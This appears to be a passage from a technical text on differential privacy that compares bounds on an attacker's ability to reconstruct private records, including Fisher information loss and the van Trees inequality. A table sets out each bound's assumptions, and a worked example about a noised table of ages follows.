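Every bound in this section covers biased attackers but requires the holder to describe what an attacker could guess without the release. The next table compares these requirements with those of the bounds based on Fisher information.

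| Bound | About the attacker | About the release | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balle and colleagues | A prior and a distance, which give a baseline | ε or the RDP cost | Chance of a close guess |
| Kulynych and colleagues | A baseline, or none for the worst case | Trade-off curve | Chance that one attack succeeds |
| Hayes and colleagues | A baseline | DP-SGD's settings | Chance of reconstruction |
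| Swanberg and colleagues | A baseline for each of several independent targets | ε or the trade-off curve | Number of successful guesses |
| Bourne and Allison | A sample from the population | DP-SGD's settings | Average error over the population |
| Fisher information loss | Nothing, but the attacker must be unbiased | Derivatives at each private record | Error for each record |
| van Trees inequality | A smooth prior and its Fisher information | Derivatives, averaged over the population | Average error over the population |

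Bourne and Allison's bound also requires that the training records be independent draws from one population and that the holder not process them together, for example by subtracting the dataset's mean or removing duplicates. If the holder trains 20 models on the same records to find good settings and an attacker could see them all, the information cap is the total for all 20. Bourne and Allison don't count such tuning runs in their own results, as is common in the field.

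Guo and colleagues note that the van Trees inequality has an interpretation similar to Balle and colleagues' bound. A limit based on DP-SGD's settings and a public baseline has a practical advantage over Fisher information loss, because the holder can calculate it before training and publish it. Bourne and Allison, however, allow the holder to estimate the entropy from the training data itself, and publishing the resulting floor would release a statistic of the private records without noise.

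Fisher information gives tighter bounds when a release depends much less on most people's records than the worst case allows. For the table of ages with 30 years of noise, Kulynych and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 99% on an attacker's chance of guessing someone's age to within five years. The best attacker succeeds 24% of the time, compared with 20% without the table. The bound is loose because the formula applies the trade-off curve for changing a newborn to a 100-year-old to everyone. A lower bound on the attacker's error calculated from the van Trees inequality avoids this problem because it uses the actual effect of one more year of age.
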